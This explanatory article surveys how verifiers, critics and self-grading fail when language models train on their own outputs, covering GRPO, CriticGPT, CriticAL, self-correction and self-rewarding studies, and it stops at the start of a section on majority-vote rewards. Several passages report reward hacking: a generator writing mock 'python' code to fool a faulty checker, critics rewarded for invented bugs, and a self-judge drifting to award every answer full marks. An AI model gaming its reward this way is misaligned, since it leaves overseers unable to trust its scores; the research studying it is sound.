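# How verifiers and task proposers fail when language models train themselves

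## How a self-improving loop works and how its verifier can err

A self-improving loop is a training procedure in which a language model learns from its own answers after an automatic check has scored them. Developers use such loops mostly for mathematics and programming, where the alternative is to pay people to write and mark worked solutions. In the most closed version, models also set the exercises and mark the answers, and no person reviews an item before the model trains on it. The marking is the weak point. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers on systems that take part in their own improvement, found that every branch of that work is limited by the reliability of the signal that defines "better".

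### One turn of the loop

Each turn of the loop has four steps. First, a proposer supplies a task, such as a theorem to prove. In many systems the proposer is a fixed list of problems, but in self-play a model writes them, so the developers also need a reward for good tasks. Second, a generator writes several answers. Third, a verifier, which can be anything from a proof checker to another language model, scores each answer, usually 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected. Fourth, an algorithm adjusts the generator's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make answers like the accepted ones more likely. The next turn starts with the updated model.

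That last step is reinforcement learning, which means learning from rewards instead of from solutions to copy. A widely used algorithm for it is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question GRPO samples a group of answers, 64 in that paper, and compares each answer's reward with the rewards of the rest:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

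Training raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative.

Suppose a group holds two correct answers and two flawed ones. A faultless verifier gives rewards of 1, 1, 0, 0, so the advantages are +1 for the correct answers and −1 for the flawed ones. If the verifier wrongly rejects one correct answer, the rewards become 1, 0, 0, 0, and that answer gets an advantage of −0.58, the same as the two flawed ones, so training makes it rarer. If the verifier instead accepts one flawed answer, that answer gets +0.58 and training makes it more common. Nothing later in the turn corrects these errors. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of verifier error, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts. When all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage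 is zero, so the model learns nothing from tasks that are far too easy or far too hard.

Training can tolerate many verifier errors if they are random. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) subtracted the share of flawed answers that a verifier accepts from the share of correct answers it accepts. Their analysis predicts that the generator still improves when the difference is positive, though more slowly, drifts when it is zero, and gets worse when it is negative. Their training runs on Python problems, with artificially corrupted rewards, changed from improvement to decline at the predicted point. Gupta and Joshi add that random errors can also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed.

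Real verifiers, though, make systematic errors, which a generator can learn to exploit or avoid. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors in an otherwise faultless checker for decimal sums. When the checker rejected correct answers in one particular format, the generator dropped the format and ended up about as good as with a clean checker. When the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, progress stalled, because by about step 50 nearly every answer earned the reward and there was almost no difference within a group to learn from. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the generator began writing mock program code with an arbitrary number as its output. Gupta and Joshi report 0.6% accuracy under that error, against 85.6% with the clean checker. This fall in true performance, which researchers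 call a collapse, happened while the training reward looked healthy. The models were small (1.7 and 7 billion parameters) and the errors artificial, so the experiment shows what can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does.

### Kinds of verifier

Chen and colleagues rank formal proof checkers such as Lean as the most reliable verifiers. These programs accept a proof only if every step follows by the rules of a logic. They can still accept a valid proof of the wrong statement, because someone has to translate the problem into formal language and the checker doesn't test whether the translation matches the original. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that reported 4,833 findings across five formal benchmarks, including vacuous statements and statements that nobody could prove.

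The next kind of verifier is execution, which runs the program and checks whether it passes its tests. Tests cover only a sample of a program's behaviour, so some wrong programs pass. When researchers expanded the tests 80-fold for HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, measured success rates fell by up to 28.9%.

Model judges, which are language models that read an answer and decide whether it is correct, rank below execution as verifiers. Gupta and Joshi report that one judge accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. On the same problems, a simple rule that compared final answers with an answer key accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of the correct ones.

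The weakest verifier is the model's agreement with itself, or its confidence. The usual version samples many answers to a question and rewards those that match the majority. This is easy to run and needs no answer key, but the majority is often wrong on hard questions. In one set of measurements, it was wrong on 25.85% of MATH-500 problems and 73.33% of problems from the much harder AIME 2024 competition.

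Researchers call a reward grounded when it is computed from something outside the model, such as a proof checker or a test run. Majority voting gives a self-consistency reward, which depends only on the model's other answers and not on whether the answer is correct.

According to Chen and colleagues, the strength of demonstrated self-improvement follows this ranking, though they call this "a qualitative pattern" and not a measured law. Their caution is warranted because a single annotator classified the papers, and 74% of them dated from 2026 itself, which left little time for anyone to repeat the results.

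Gupta and Joshi would also classify verifiers differently, because they think what a verifier checks and who built it predict its errors better than the family it belongs to. For example, when language models wrote the tests for program repairs, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected the known-good repair. *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark of checking programs that models write for agent tasks, similarly found that checkers that rejected every test case of their task produced between 87.9% and 96.0% of each model's false rejections. When models write the tests as well as the answers, running code does not by itself make the verification reliable.

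### Misses, false alarms and hallucinated flaws

A verifier that only accepts or rejects answers can accept a flawed one (a miss) or reject a correct one (a false alarm). Most papers call a miss a "false positive" and a false alarm a "false negative", with "positive" meaning accepted. Both terms depend on what counts as flawed. An answer that reaches the right number by invalid steps is correct if only the number matters, but accepting it is a miss if the reasoning matters too. A proof consists entirely of reasoning, so accepting one with invalid steps is a miss.

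A critic, a language model that writes out the defects it finds, can also report a defect that does not exist, called a hallucinated flaw. This is easy to confuse with a false alarm, which is the rejection of a correct answer. Suppose the fourth line of a proof divides by a quantity that may be zero, but a critic rejects the proof by claiming that the ninth line, which is fine, misapplies a theorem. Anyone who counts only verdicts will record a success, because the critic was right to reject the proof even though it invented the reason. A checker can also raise a false alarm without inventing a flaw, as when it rejects "0.5" because the key has "1/2".

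The invented reason does no harm if only the score reaches the generator, because rejecting the faulty proof still trains the generator correctly. But if the generator revises its proof from the written critique, it will rework line nine and leave line four unchanged. A critic rewarded only for correct verdicts receives full reward in this case, so its training does nothing to discourage inventing reasons. Developers later addressed this by adding meta-verifiers, models that judge whether the reported defects are real.

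The best evidence about where verifiers' invented reasons come from is indirect. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran 15 models both as generators and as verifiers, and found that verifiers tend to solve the problem themselves and then compare answers. In 39.1% of the false alarms on hard problems, the verifier had made a mistake in its own solution and rejected a correct answer for disagreeing with it. A language model counted these cases, and it examined only false alarms, so the figure doesn't measure how often correct rejections rest on the same kind of mistake.

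### The generation-verification gap

Without outside help, a self-improving loop can gain from the model's own verdicts only if the model judges answers better than it produces them. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the accuracy of the answers that the verifier rates highly minus the accuracy of all the generator's answers.

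Suppose a verifier catches 90% of flawed proofs and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones. Given 1,000 proofs, half of them flawed, it accepts 450 sound proofs and 50 flawed ones. Filtering raises accuracy from 50% to 90%, a gap of 40 percentage points.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses a variant in which the verifier picks one of several answers, and the gap is positive if the pick is right more often than a single attempt. The gap was positive on three of the paper's test sets when the answer was picked by majority vote. This gap is why a self-consistency reward can teach a model anything.

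Song and colleagues measured the gap on school and competition mathematics. In the smallest models, such as the half-billion-parameter Qwen-2, nearly every verification method produced no gap, even though the models solved a fair number of the problems. The gap was larger with stronger verifiers and smaller with stronger generators. When a model trained repeatedly on its own filtered answers, the gap fell to zero within a few rounds. Some of the shrinkage occurs because accurate generators have less room to improve. A generator that is right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point. Song and colleagues therefore also report a relative gap, which divides the gain by the largest gain possible.

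### What happens to rejections as the generator improves

The table shows what happens when the generator improves but the verifier doesn't change. The verifier's two rates stay fixed, and only the number of flawed proofs among the 1,000 changes.

| Flawed proofs | Flawed proofs rejected | Sound proofs rejected | Share of rejections that are right | Share of acceptances that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
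| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% | 90% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% | 98.8% |
| 20 | 18 | 98 | 16% | 99.8% |

When 500 of the 1,000 proofs are flawed, 450 of the verifier's 500 rejections are right. When only 100 are flawed, it still catches 90 of them, but it also rejects 90 of the 900 sound proofs, so only half of its 180 rejections are right. As flawed proofs become rarer, the verifier has fewer to catch and more sound proofs to reject by mistake, which makes its rejections less reliable even though its acceptances become more reliable.

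This need not ruin the training signal. The quantity that Rad and colleagues track, 90% minus 10%, is the same in every row, so if the errors are random, the scores still push the generator in the right direction. The harm comes from acting on individual rejections, as when a mathematician reads through flagged proofs, a generator rewrites them, or a developer collects them as examples for the next critic.

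*HALLMARK* (2026) measured how often language models err when checking papers for bad references, and then calculated how accurate their flags would be under realistic conditions. If 2% of references are bad, 4.0% of GPT-5.1's flags would be correct, compared with 9.3% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Gemini caught fewer bad references but raised far fewer false alarms. When flaws are rare, reducing false alarms improves the accuracy of a verifier's flags more than catching a few more flaws does.

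Fixed error rates are a simplification, because a verifier's errors depend on the generator and the difficulty of the problem. Zhou and colleagues found that one verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from a weak generator but only 17% of those from a strong one. They suggest that weak generators contradict themselves, while strong ones reason consistently from an early mistake. Verifiers also accepted correct answers slightly more often when the generator was strong, which works against the effect in the table. But false alarms were more common on harder problems. By Gupta and Joshi's account of the same study, they affected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, against 0.6% for the easiest quarter. A proposer that keeps raising the difficulty as the generator improves could therefore increase both false alarms and misses.

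It is less certain how much of this comes from the generator's strength itself. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) re-examined one reported link between a generator's accuracy and its rate of misses, and found that the link disappeared when the acceptance threshold was set separately for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed. Either way, the paper's advice to measure the verifier again whenever the generator changes still holds.

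## Critics that find real bugs and invent others (2022 to 2024)

OpenAI researchers trained the early critics to help people grade a model's answers, not to run a training loop without people. The models are several generations old, so their error rates are a poor guide to current systems. The work is still relevant because the researchers had to deal with hallucinated flaws from the start, and they found that the critics that caught the most real bugs also invented the most bugs.

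### Recognising a flaw and stating it

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned language models to critique short summaries, each covering one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story. One summary said that a story about a quiet king was set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique objected that the setting was a video game. The models learned by imitating critiques that people had written, without any reward.

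Each model learned to write summaries, say whether a summary contained a flaw, describe the flaw, judge whether a critique was valid and helpful, and revise summaries. Because one model learned all these tasks together, the critic should have any information that the generator had about a summary's mistakes.

Labelers who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than labelers working alone. They also found the intended flaw 50% more often in summaries that people had written to be deliberately misleading. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to criticize.

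Saunders and colleagues then compared how well a model recognised flawed answers with how well it stated the flaws. A model can assign a high probability to "this summary is flawed" and still write a critique that misses the flaw. They checked whether this gap narrows as models grow, both on summaries and on artificial tasks such as adding six-digit numbers, where a program can check each critique. They found no clear trend, and concluded that even large models probably have relevant knowledge they don't put into their critiques.

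The researchers required the model to write a critique even when the summary was perfect. Because the model had no way to report that nothing was wrong, it was likely to invent flaws in good summaries. The researchers relied on the model's yes-or-no judgments to deal with this. One score could determine whether to ask for a critique, and another whether to keep it afterwards.

### Planting bugs to train a critic

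In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that reviews Python code written by ChatGPT. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was also used to train ChatGPT. In RLHF, people compare a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning trains the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

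To do this for critiques, people have to be able to tell a good critique from a bad one, which is hard with unfamiliar code. Raters may not notice a serious bug that the critique missed, and they may be unable to check an obscure claim. Many answers also contain no serious bug to find. The researchers therefore paid contractors to plant bugs, which they called tampering. The full procedure had five steps:

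1. A contractor edits a ChatGPT answer to insert a subtle bug and describes the bug as if they had caught it in a code review.
2. The contractor runs an existing critic on the altered code and checks that it misses the bug in at least one of three samples. If the critic finds the bug too easily, the contractor tries a trickier one.
3. The same contractor compares three model-written critiques with a fourth made from their own description of the bug. They rate each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it caught the planted bug, whether it missed other severe problems, and whether it contains a nitpick (a trivial complaint) or a fake problem. They also give an overall rating.
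4. The researchers train a reward model to predict the overall rankings.
5. They optimise the critic against that reward model with a reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO).

In one example from the paper, ChatGPT wrote a function that returns a list of *n* separate empty lists. The contractor changed it to `[[]] * n`, which looks equivalent but creates *n* references to a single list, so editing one element changes all of them.

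The researchers didn't strictly enforce the one-in-three rule, but they report that it made the bugs noticeably subtler. They also replaced the contractors' critic twice during the project, so many of the later bugs were ones an early version of CriticGPT could miss.

Planted bugs made the ratings more consistent. Raters agreed with each other much more often about whether a critique had caught a known bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. Critics trained without any tampered code did far worse, though the researchers measured this drop with GPT-4 in place of human raters. They suspect that noisier ratings had produced a worse reward model.

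The bugs that people planted differed from the ones that models write. They were more severe on average and harder for people to spot. CriticGPT learned not to report many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs, which made it relatively weaker on naturally occurring ones.

### What CriticGPT caught and what it invented

McAleese and colleagues tested the critics on code with planted bugs and on code with natural bugs, meaning ChatGPT errors that an earlier contractor had caught. On the planted bugs, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT, prompted to write critiques, caught many more of these bugs than the human reviewers did. The researchers roughly extrapolated that ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times more pre-training compute to catch as many planted bugs as CriticGPT.

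On the natural bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 62.8% of comparisons and to ChatGPT's in 62.7%. Both figures round to 63%, so they are easy to confuse. The paper's abstract reports the comparison with humans, while OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), reports the one with ChatGPT.

The human reviewers were contractors who reported a median of five years' Python experience. They typically spent about fifty minutes on a review and could run the code. McAleese and colleagues attribute their weaker results mainly to shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries, and last to the difficulty of the bugs. They think some people could surely outperform the models, but the comparison was with the people who were producing OpenAI's training data.

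A preferred critique can still contain invented bugs. Contractors working alone had the lowest rates of hallucinated bugs and nitpicks, followed by contractors helped by CriticGPT, then CriticGPT alone, then ChatGPT. The paper's charts don't print exact values, but they show humans far below both models. The paper calls CriticGPT's absolute rate "still quite high".

In one of the paper's samples, CriticGPT raised both real and doubtful complaints. The code was supposed to open files only inside the directory `/safedir`, and it checked whether the file's path started with those characters. CriticGPT correctly pointed out that a similarly named directory would pass the check. It also complained that opening the file only for reading ignored "potential use-cases" and could create vulnerabilities, though nobody had asked for those uses. The paper notes that the critic overstated the severity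 of these other issues.

In the human-machine teams, contractors started from a critique that CriticGPT had written. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own. The resulting critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented problems. However, OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes mislabelled answers after seeing a hallucinated bug.

In another test, the researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second reviewers gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. So the critic found errors that people had missed,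 but about three quarters of its reports on these answers didn't reveal a problem that serious. Some of those reports presumably described real but minor problems, so 76% is not a hallucination rate. The comparison with 6% is also loose, since reviewers with critiques saw only answers the critic had flagged, and the critiques may have swayed them.

In the most direct test of whether critiques improve human judgment, critiques from an early GPT-4-sized critic didn't significantly help contractors. The contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a competition programming problem passed its tests, without running any code. The researchers suspect the critic was at a disadvantage, because they had sampled many times to find solutions to such hard problems but gave the critic only one attempt at each critique.

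McAleese and colleagues also returned to the gap between recognising a flaw and stating it. They trained classifiers to detect whether code had been tampered with. On the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug around 54% of the time. The critics could often state a flaw that a classifier had failed to recognise, the reverse of what Saunders and colleagues had worried about. A yes-or-no classifier is therefore a poor measure of all the information a model has about an answer.

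### Why catching more bugs meant inventing more

A critic's precision is the share of its reported problems that are real, and its recall is the share of real problems that it reports. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, and that models that hallucinated bugs more often also caught more planted and natural ones. They found this unsurprising because a longer list of complaints is more likely to include both any particular bug and a mistake.

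Better training can improve both precision and recall. CriticGPT scored higher on both for natural bugs than a version of ChatGPT trained with a similar amount of data and compute. But any one critic still involved a trade-off between reporting more and being right more often. Reinforcement learning alone made CriticGPT more cautious, and its critiques were sometimes less comprehensive than those of the full ChatGPT.

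To control this choice without retraining, the researchers developed a search procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search. Each CriticGPT comment begins by quoting, or highlighting, a passage of code. The procedure forces the critic to produce such highlights, so that it has to find something to comment on, and generates 28 samples for each piece of code. It then selects the critique with the highest value of

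reward-model score + (length modifier × number of highlights)

The length modifier is a fixed bonus per highlighted passage. Suppose a program has three bugs and the search has produced three critiques. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration:

| Highlights | Real bugs among them | Reward-model score | Total with modifier 0 | Total with modifier 0.3 | Total with modifier 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
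| 1 | 1 | 2.0 | **2.0** | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | **2.4** | 3.0 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.1 | **3.3** |

With no bonus, the search picks the critique with one comment, which is correct, so precision is 100% but recall is only 33%. With a bonus of 0.3, it picks the critique with three comments, and precision and recall are both 67%. With a bonus of 0.5, it picks the longest critique, which catches every bug, but half of its comments are false.

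The researchers tried four settings of the modifier. The standard version of CriticGPT averaged four highlights. Varying the modifier produced a curve of comprehensiveness against avoidance of spurious claims. The human-machine teams achieved a better tradeoff than any point on the models' curve, because a person can delete a false comment and keep the true ones next to it.

McAleese and colleagues didn't know which point on the curve would be best for training ChatGPT. Finding out would have required collecting separate training data and training a separate model for each setting, which was too expensive. They assumed instead that catching more bugs leads to better labels and so to better models. They acknowledged that this assumption could fail if critics introduce consistent biases.

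OpenAI later chose different points for different uses. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe CriticGPT as unsuitable for deployment and present a newer code reviewer that gives up some recall for precision. They want it to report a finding only when the expected benefit outweighs the costs:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

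Busy programmers need time to check each comment, and a few false ones can destroy their trust in the tool. Trębacz and colleagues consider it acceptable for automatic checks used in training to be over-sensitive and prioritise catching mistakes. They warn that a single verifier used for both jobs risks failing at both.

### How training can reward invention

CriticGPT's training penalised invented bugs to some extent. Raters were told to favour accurate and concise critiques, and the trained critic hallucinated less than ChatGPT. But three features of the training could still have rewarded the critic for reporting bugs that weren't there. The paper documents all three features, though their effect on the critic is mostly inference.

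McAleese and colleagues report that most of the training code contained a bug, since the large majority of the data came from tampering. A critic trained this way probably learns to expect a bug and seldom gets practice at finding nothing wrong, but they didn't isolate this effect. Their two main test sets also consisted of code with known bugs, so the hallucination rates don't show how often CriticGPT would have objected to correct code.

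Longer critiques also tended to get higher ratings for comprehensiveness and for catching the planted bug, and the paper reports that they contained more hallucinations and nitpicks. The paper doesn't show that the overall scores used to train the reward model favoured longer critiques. CriticGPT was cautious after reinforcement learning alone, which suggests that any such effect was limited. The clear push towards longer critiques came from the search bonus, which the researchers added deliberately.

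Raters can check whether a critique mentions a known bug more easily than whether its other claims are true. McAleese and colleagues planted bugs partly because some claims are obscure, and raters agreed more about planted bugs, which supports the point. But a planted bug gives raters a reference only for that bug, so they still have to work out for themselves whether an unrelated complaint is real.

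Training can encourage a critic to invent bugs if raters miss enough of them. Suppose a speculative comment has a 20% chance of being right. A correct comment earns one point, while an invented one loses a point if the rater notices and scores zero otherwise. If raters notice every invention, the comment averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, and training discourages it. If they notice only one invention in five, it averages 0.2 − 0.16 = +0.04 points, and training encourages it.

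### Accepting a criticism only if the data support it

*CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) criticizes statistical models, meaning equations that scientists fit to data. A language model proposes criticisms, and a program accepts only those that pass a statistical test.

The language model first reads a description of the data and the statistical model, then writes short Python functions that each compute a number the statistical model might get wrong. For example, one function might compute how much an indoor measurement differs between floors of a house. The system then generates many artificial datasets from the statistical model and computes the same number for each. If the statistical model is adequate, the number from the real data should be typical of those from the artificial datasets. The p-value is the share of artificial datasets with a number at least as large as the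 real one, so a small p-value means that the statistical model rarely produces data like the real data on that measure.

Testing many criticisms raises the risk of accepting a false one. With 20 independent tests at a threshold of 1%, there is an 18% chance that at least one passes by luck. Li and colleagues therefore apply a Bonferroni correction, which in effect multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. If 3 of 10,000 artificial datasets match or exceed the number from the real data, the p-value is 0.0003, which becomes 0.006 after correcting for 20 tests and still passes the 1% threshold. If 20 datasets do, the p-value of 0.002 becomes 0.04 and the system discards the criticism.

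The first test used artificial data about radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. Radon levels depended on the floor and the amount of uranium, but the statistical model left out the floor. The data also included two irrelevant variables with plausible names. The system generated 20 criticisms and kept five. Four correctly identified the missing floor variable, and the fifth correctly noted that the model got the range of radon values wrong but didn't identify why. An ordinary language-model critic gave generic advice. When a second model used that advice to revise the equations, it often added every available variable, including the irrelevant ones.

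They then measured error rates on pairs of models and datasets for which they knew the right answer. In some pairs the model itself had generated the data, so any reported discrepancy was false. In others the model had a known defect, such as a bell curve fitted to data with many more extreme values than a bell curve predicts. The rate of false positives, or invented flaws, followed the chosen significance threshold, so a stricter threshold produces correspondingly fewer of them. At the same false positive rate, the system also found more of the real defects than a method with test statistics fixed in advance.

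This check against invented criticisms works only if data can be simulated from the thing being criticized. That is possible for a statistical model but not for a mathematical proof, and usually not for a program's output unless someone already knows what the output should be. The test also covers only the number that the Python function computes, not the explanation that a language model then writes. A criticism can pass the test and still be of little use for fixing the statistical model. In the radon example, the complaint about the range of values was true, but in response the revising model added variables indiscriminately.

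## Models that grade their own work (2023 to 2026)

CriticGPT worked with people who could delete its false comments, and CriticAL's criticisms had to pass a statistical test. Other researchers tried letting models find their own mistakes without an outside check. They hoped the models' generation-verification gap was large enough for this to work.

### Asking a model to correct itself

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could correct their own answers. Three prompts had the model answer a question, review its answer for problems, and then answer again with the review in its prompt. The model could do this for up to two rounds. The questions included school maths word problems from GSM8K and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge from CommonSenseQA.

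Earlier studies had reported large gains from such loops. Huang and colleagues found that those studies had used the correct answers to decide when to stop. The loop ended as soon as an answer was right, so the model never had the chance to spoil it. They ran the loop with and without this help:

| Model | Test | First answer | Answer key decides when to stop | Two rounds without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
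| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Reviewing can hurt an accurate model because most of its answers are already right. GPT-4 first got 191 of 200 sampled maths problems right, so reviewing could correct at most nine answers but could spoil 191. It ended with 178 right. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the maths problems, and when it changed an answer, it went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. On CommonSenseQA, the wrong options often look relevant, and the researchers suggest that asking the model to look for problems pushed it towards one of them.

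The wording of the request affected accuracy, but no version improved it. When the researchers asked GPT-4-Turbo only to verify its answer and explain, its GSM8K accuracy fell from 91.5% to 91.0% after two rounds, a difference of one question in 200. Llama-2, a weaker model, fell from 62% to between 30.5% and 41.5%, depending on the prompt.

Huang and colleagues also tested debate, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. With nine responses per question, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote over nine separate answers scored 88.2%. The researchers concluded that debate was an inefficient way of reaching agreement and that the critiques added nothing.

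### Checking plans and puzzles

Planning problems allow a cleaner test, because a program can check each solution without error. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested GPT-4 on three kinds of task: combining four numbers to make 24, colouring a graph so that no two connected points share a colour, and planning. The planning tasks included Blocksworld, where the model must list the moves that rearrange a set of blocks.

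They avoided multiple-choice questions because a program that guesses without repeating itself can solve a question with *n* options after at most *n* − 1 rejections. The same objection applies to GPT-3.5's 89.7% in the table above.

In one experiment, GPT-4 proposed a solution and then checked it in a separate query. If GPT-4 accepted the solution, the loop ended. Otherwise, its critique and all the earlier attempts went into the next prompt, for up to 15 rounds. In almost every domain, GPT-4 did worse with this loop than without it, and more rounds made the results worse still. A major cause was that GPT-4 often rejected valid solutions it had found.

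Accepting wrong answers can be just as damaging. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023) reports a test on 100 Blocksworld problems, for which the generator produced 55 valid plans and 45 invalid ones. The model checking them rejected only one valid plan, but it accepted 38 invalid ones. Of the 92 plans it accepted, 59% were valid (54 plans), only slightly more than the 55% that were valid before checking.

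When Stechly and colleagues replaced the model's verdicts with those of a sound checker, which never accepts a wrong solution, performance rose substantially in every domain. Detailed feedback often helped no more than simply telling the model its answer was wrong. The researchers then removed the feedback and history and resent the same prompt until the checker accepted an answer. This kept most of the gain, and sometimes all of it.

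Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of producing a valid plan, independently of the others. With a sound checker, the chance of finding a valid plan within 15 attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or 96%. A checker with the error rates from the 100 Blocksworld problems accepts 98% of valid plans and 84% of invalid ones, so the loop almost always stops within two attempts, and the accepted plan is valid only about 23% of the time.

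Sound feedback also helped GPT-4 solve problems it had already failed. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 received error reports from VAL, a plan-checking program, and then solved 82% of the Blocksworld problems and 70% of the logistics problems that it had first got wrong.

These experiments used models from 2023, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models, but they did change what researchers build. Chen and colleagues report that almost every new system for revising answers now takes its criticism from an outside signal, such as the results of running code or searching documents. Unaided revision still seems somewhat useful for explicit constraints that a model can reread and check. It can also improve style. In a study of literary translation, a second pass improved fluency and terminology much more than faithfulness to the original.

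### Training a model on its own grades

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta (2024) trained a model on the grades it gave its own answers. They started with Llama 2 70B, which they first taught to answer instructions and to score answers out of five. In each later round, the model wrote several answers to each new instruction and scored them. The researchers then trained it to prefer the highest-scoring answer to each instruction over the lowest-scoring one. The updated model wrote and scored the next batch.

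Over the rounds, the model did better on AlpacaEval, a test in which a GPT-4 model compares models' answers to general instructions. When it acted as a judge, its rankings also matched human rankings more often. Its answers became much longer, and judges often favour long answers even when the extra text isn't useful.

This procedure did not directly train the model's judging after the first round. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) added a third role for the same model. The model answered as before, wrote several judgements of each answer, and then compared those judgements in pairs as a meta-judge. Training now favoured the winning judgements as well as the winning answers, and a separate rule kept length down. Llama-3-8B's score on AlpacaEval rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, a larger gain than it made without training on judgements.

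The meta-judge became biased towards whichever judgement gave the higher score, so the judge learned to give fives, which no longer separated good answers from mediocre ones. A judgement's position in the prompt also affected the meta-judge's choice. The judge's agreement with people improved at first, but the gain did not last into the later rounds.

Adding roles doesn't add evidence when the same weights are used for all of them. Suppose a model has learned that 91 is prime. It gives that answer, then as the judge it repeats the error and awards full marks. As the meta-judge, it rates the judgement as well reasoned because of the same error. Extra roles can still catch mistakes that vary between attempts, such as a dropped minus sign, because the model may not repeat them when it checks the answer.

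### One error in two places

A model may fail to correct its own error because it lacks the knowledge to recognize it, or because it has the knowledge but doesn't use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by changing only where the error appears. The error is either in the model's own unfinished answer, which the model continues, or in the user's message, to which the model replies.

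The errors came from three sources: trivial questions with wrong answers, such as 1 + 1 = 3; school maths solutions into which another model had inserted a mistake; and harder maths solutions with errors that models had really made. Tsui defines the blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's own answer / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

On the school maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer 65.2% of the time when the error was the user's and 1.9% of the time when it was the model's own. Its blind spot is therefore 1 − 1.9/65.2, or 97.1%. The average blind spot across 14 models that don't reason at length before answering was 64.5%, which means they recovered from an error in their own answer about a third as often as from the same error in a user's message. The blind spot measures this relative drop, not the share of errors that models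 miss.

Training data is a likely cause. People who write example answers seldom leave in a mistake and then correct it. Tsui counted correction markers, such as "Wait", "But" and "However", in datasets that developers use to teach models to follow instructions. In the ordinary datasets, the median answer contained none. In two large datasets written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the median answers contained 30 and 170.

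Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. On the school maths problems, it raised accuracy from 18.3% to 79.6%, close to the 88.1% that the models reached when the error was in the user's message. "But" and "However" raised it only to about 60%. On the harder problems, "Wait" raised accuracy from 20.0% to 50.4%, compared with 62.0% when the error was in the user's message.

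Tsui also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 samples from a reasoning model, which cut Llama's blind spot by 76%. On the school problems, the fine-tuned model recovered from 36.3% of its own errors, up from 1.9%. But it also corrected fewer of the user's errors (55.6%, down from 65.2%), and because the blind spot is a ratio of the two rates, this accounts for part of the cut. Reasoning models showed little or no blind spot.

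Llama's internal activity differs depending on where the error appears. Tsui averaged this difference and subtracted it while the model was processing its own error. Accuracy on the school problems rose from 1.9% to 25.8%, while subtracting a random pattern of the same size had no effect. Adding "Wait" barely changed this activity, so it seems to work in some other way.

Two limits of the benchmark matter for a training loop. Every answer in it contains an error, so the results don't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer, as happened in the experiments of Huang and colleagues. Models also recover more easily from planted errors than from natural ones. When Tsui took errors that small models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may be unable to recognise the rest, no matter whose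 answer they appear in.

### Rewarding the majority answer

Developers can use a self-consistency reward instead of asking a model for a verdict. Here, the reward is 1 for an answer that matches the majority vote and 0 for any other.

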